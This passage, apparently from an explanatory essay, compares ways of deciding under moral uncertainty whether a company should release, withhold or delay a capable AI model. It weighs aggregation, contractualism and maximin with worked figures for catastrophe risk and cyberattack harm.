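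Another method is to choose the option most likely to be right. Contractualism and maximin both forbid the release and together have 60% of the decision-maker's confidence, so the company withholds the model. This method ignores how much is at stake. In another of Frank Jackson's examples, a doctor can prescribe one of three drugs for a minor skin complaint. The first would partly cure it. Of the other two, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. The doctor should clearly prescribe the partial cure, even though one of the other drugs is certain to be better.

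A third method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, does take the stakes into account. It multiplies the value of an option under each theory by one's confidence in that theory, then adds up the results. Under aggregation, the release is worth 90 lives. If one has 40% confidence in aggregation, the release should go ahead unless it is, on average, as bad as 60 deaths or more under the other two theories. But contractualism and maximin do not measure wrongs in deaths, and philosophers disagree about whether such comparisons make sense.

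Two versions of aggregation are easier to compare, since both can count the life of someone alive today in the same way. But the version with the higher stakes then dominates the result. Someone only 1% confident that 10¹⁷ future people count would have to treat a catastrophe as the loss of about 10¹⁵ lives. Once the attack risk was gone, their limit on p would be 1 in 10 trillion, 125,000 times stricter than if they ignored future people. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticises the method for allowing this kind of domination and proposes alternatives.

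*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) recommends a vote in which each theory's weight is proportional to one's confidence in it, however high the stakes are according to that theory. Suppose the company can release the model now, withhold it permanently, or wait two months while the hospitals repair their software. Aggregation, with 40% of the vote, slightly favors immediate release, by 90 lives to 83. Contractualism and maximin, with 60% between them, both favor waiting, so waiting wins.

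Ted Lockhart's method also takes account of how strongly each theory favours its best option. It scores each theory's best available option 1 and its worst 0. When these scores are weighted by confidence in each theory, waiting two months scores 0.97, immediate release 0.4 and permanent withholding less than 0.6. Waiting scores highest because it is the best option under two of the theories and nearly the best under the third. However, the method rescales the theories for every new decision, so a series of decisions can turn out worse than necessary according to every theory. For this one choice, the two-month delay is still a sensible compromise, even though the theories do not agree on it.

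### Whether the estimates are precise enough

Sometimes the choice of threshold makes no practical difference, because nobody can measure risk precisely enough to tell some thresholds apart. Anterola and colleagues calculate how far a company would have to restrict a model as capable as Mythos Preview to keep the added harm from cyberattacks below $1 billion a year. With their central assumptions, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of what public access would bring, or to about 0.74% for a limit of $500 million.

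These figures depend on an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs $500 billion a year, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That tenfold uncertainty is much larger than the twofold difference between the limits, so there is little point arguing over which limit is right. But public access would exceed the $1 billion limit across the whole range. If the other assumptions are roughly correct, we can therefore reject unrestricted release, but we cannot tell exactly how much restriction is enough.

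Suppose the 1% chance of a deadly attack in the example release could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, putting the true figure between 0.1% and 10%. If p is zero, an aggregator would release the model at any point below 10%, while an ex ante contractualist, whose limit is 0.01%, would withhold it throughout the range. Better data would not change either verdict, so the company has to decide which theory to follow.

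With the attack risk gone, suppose the best estimate of p is 1 in 100 million and has the same tenfold uncertainty, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 million. The aggregator's limit of 1.25 in 100 million and the contractualist's limit of 5 in 100 million both fall inside that range, so the company can't tell with confidence under either theory whether the release is acceptable. Here it would learn more from a better estimate of p than from settling which theory is right.
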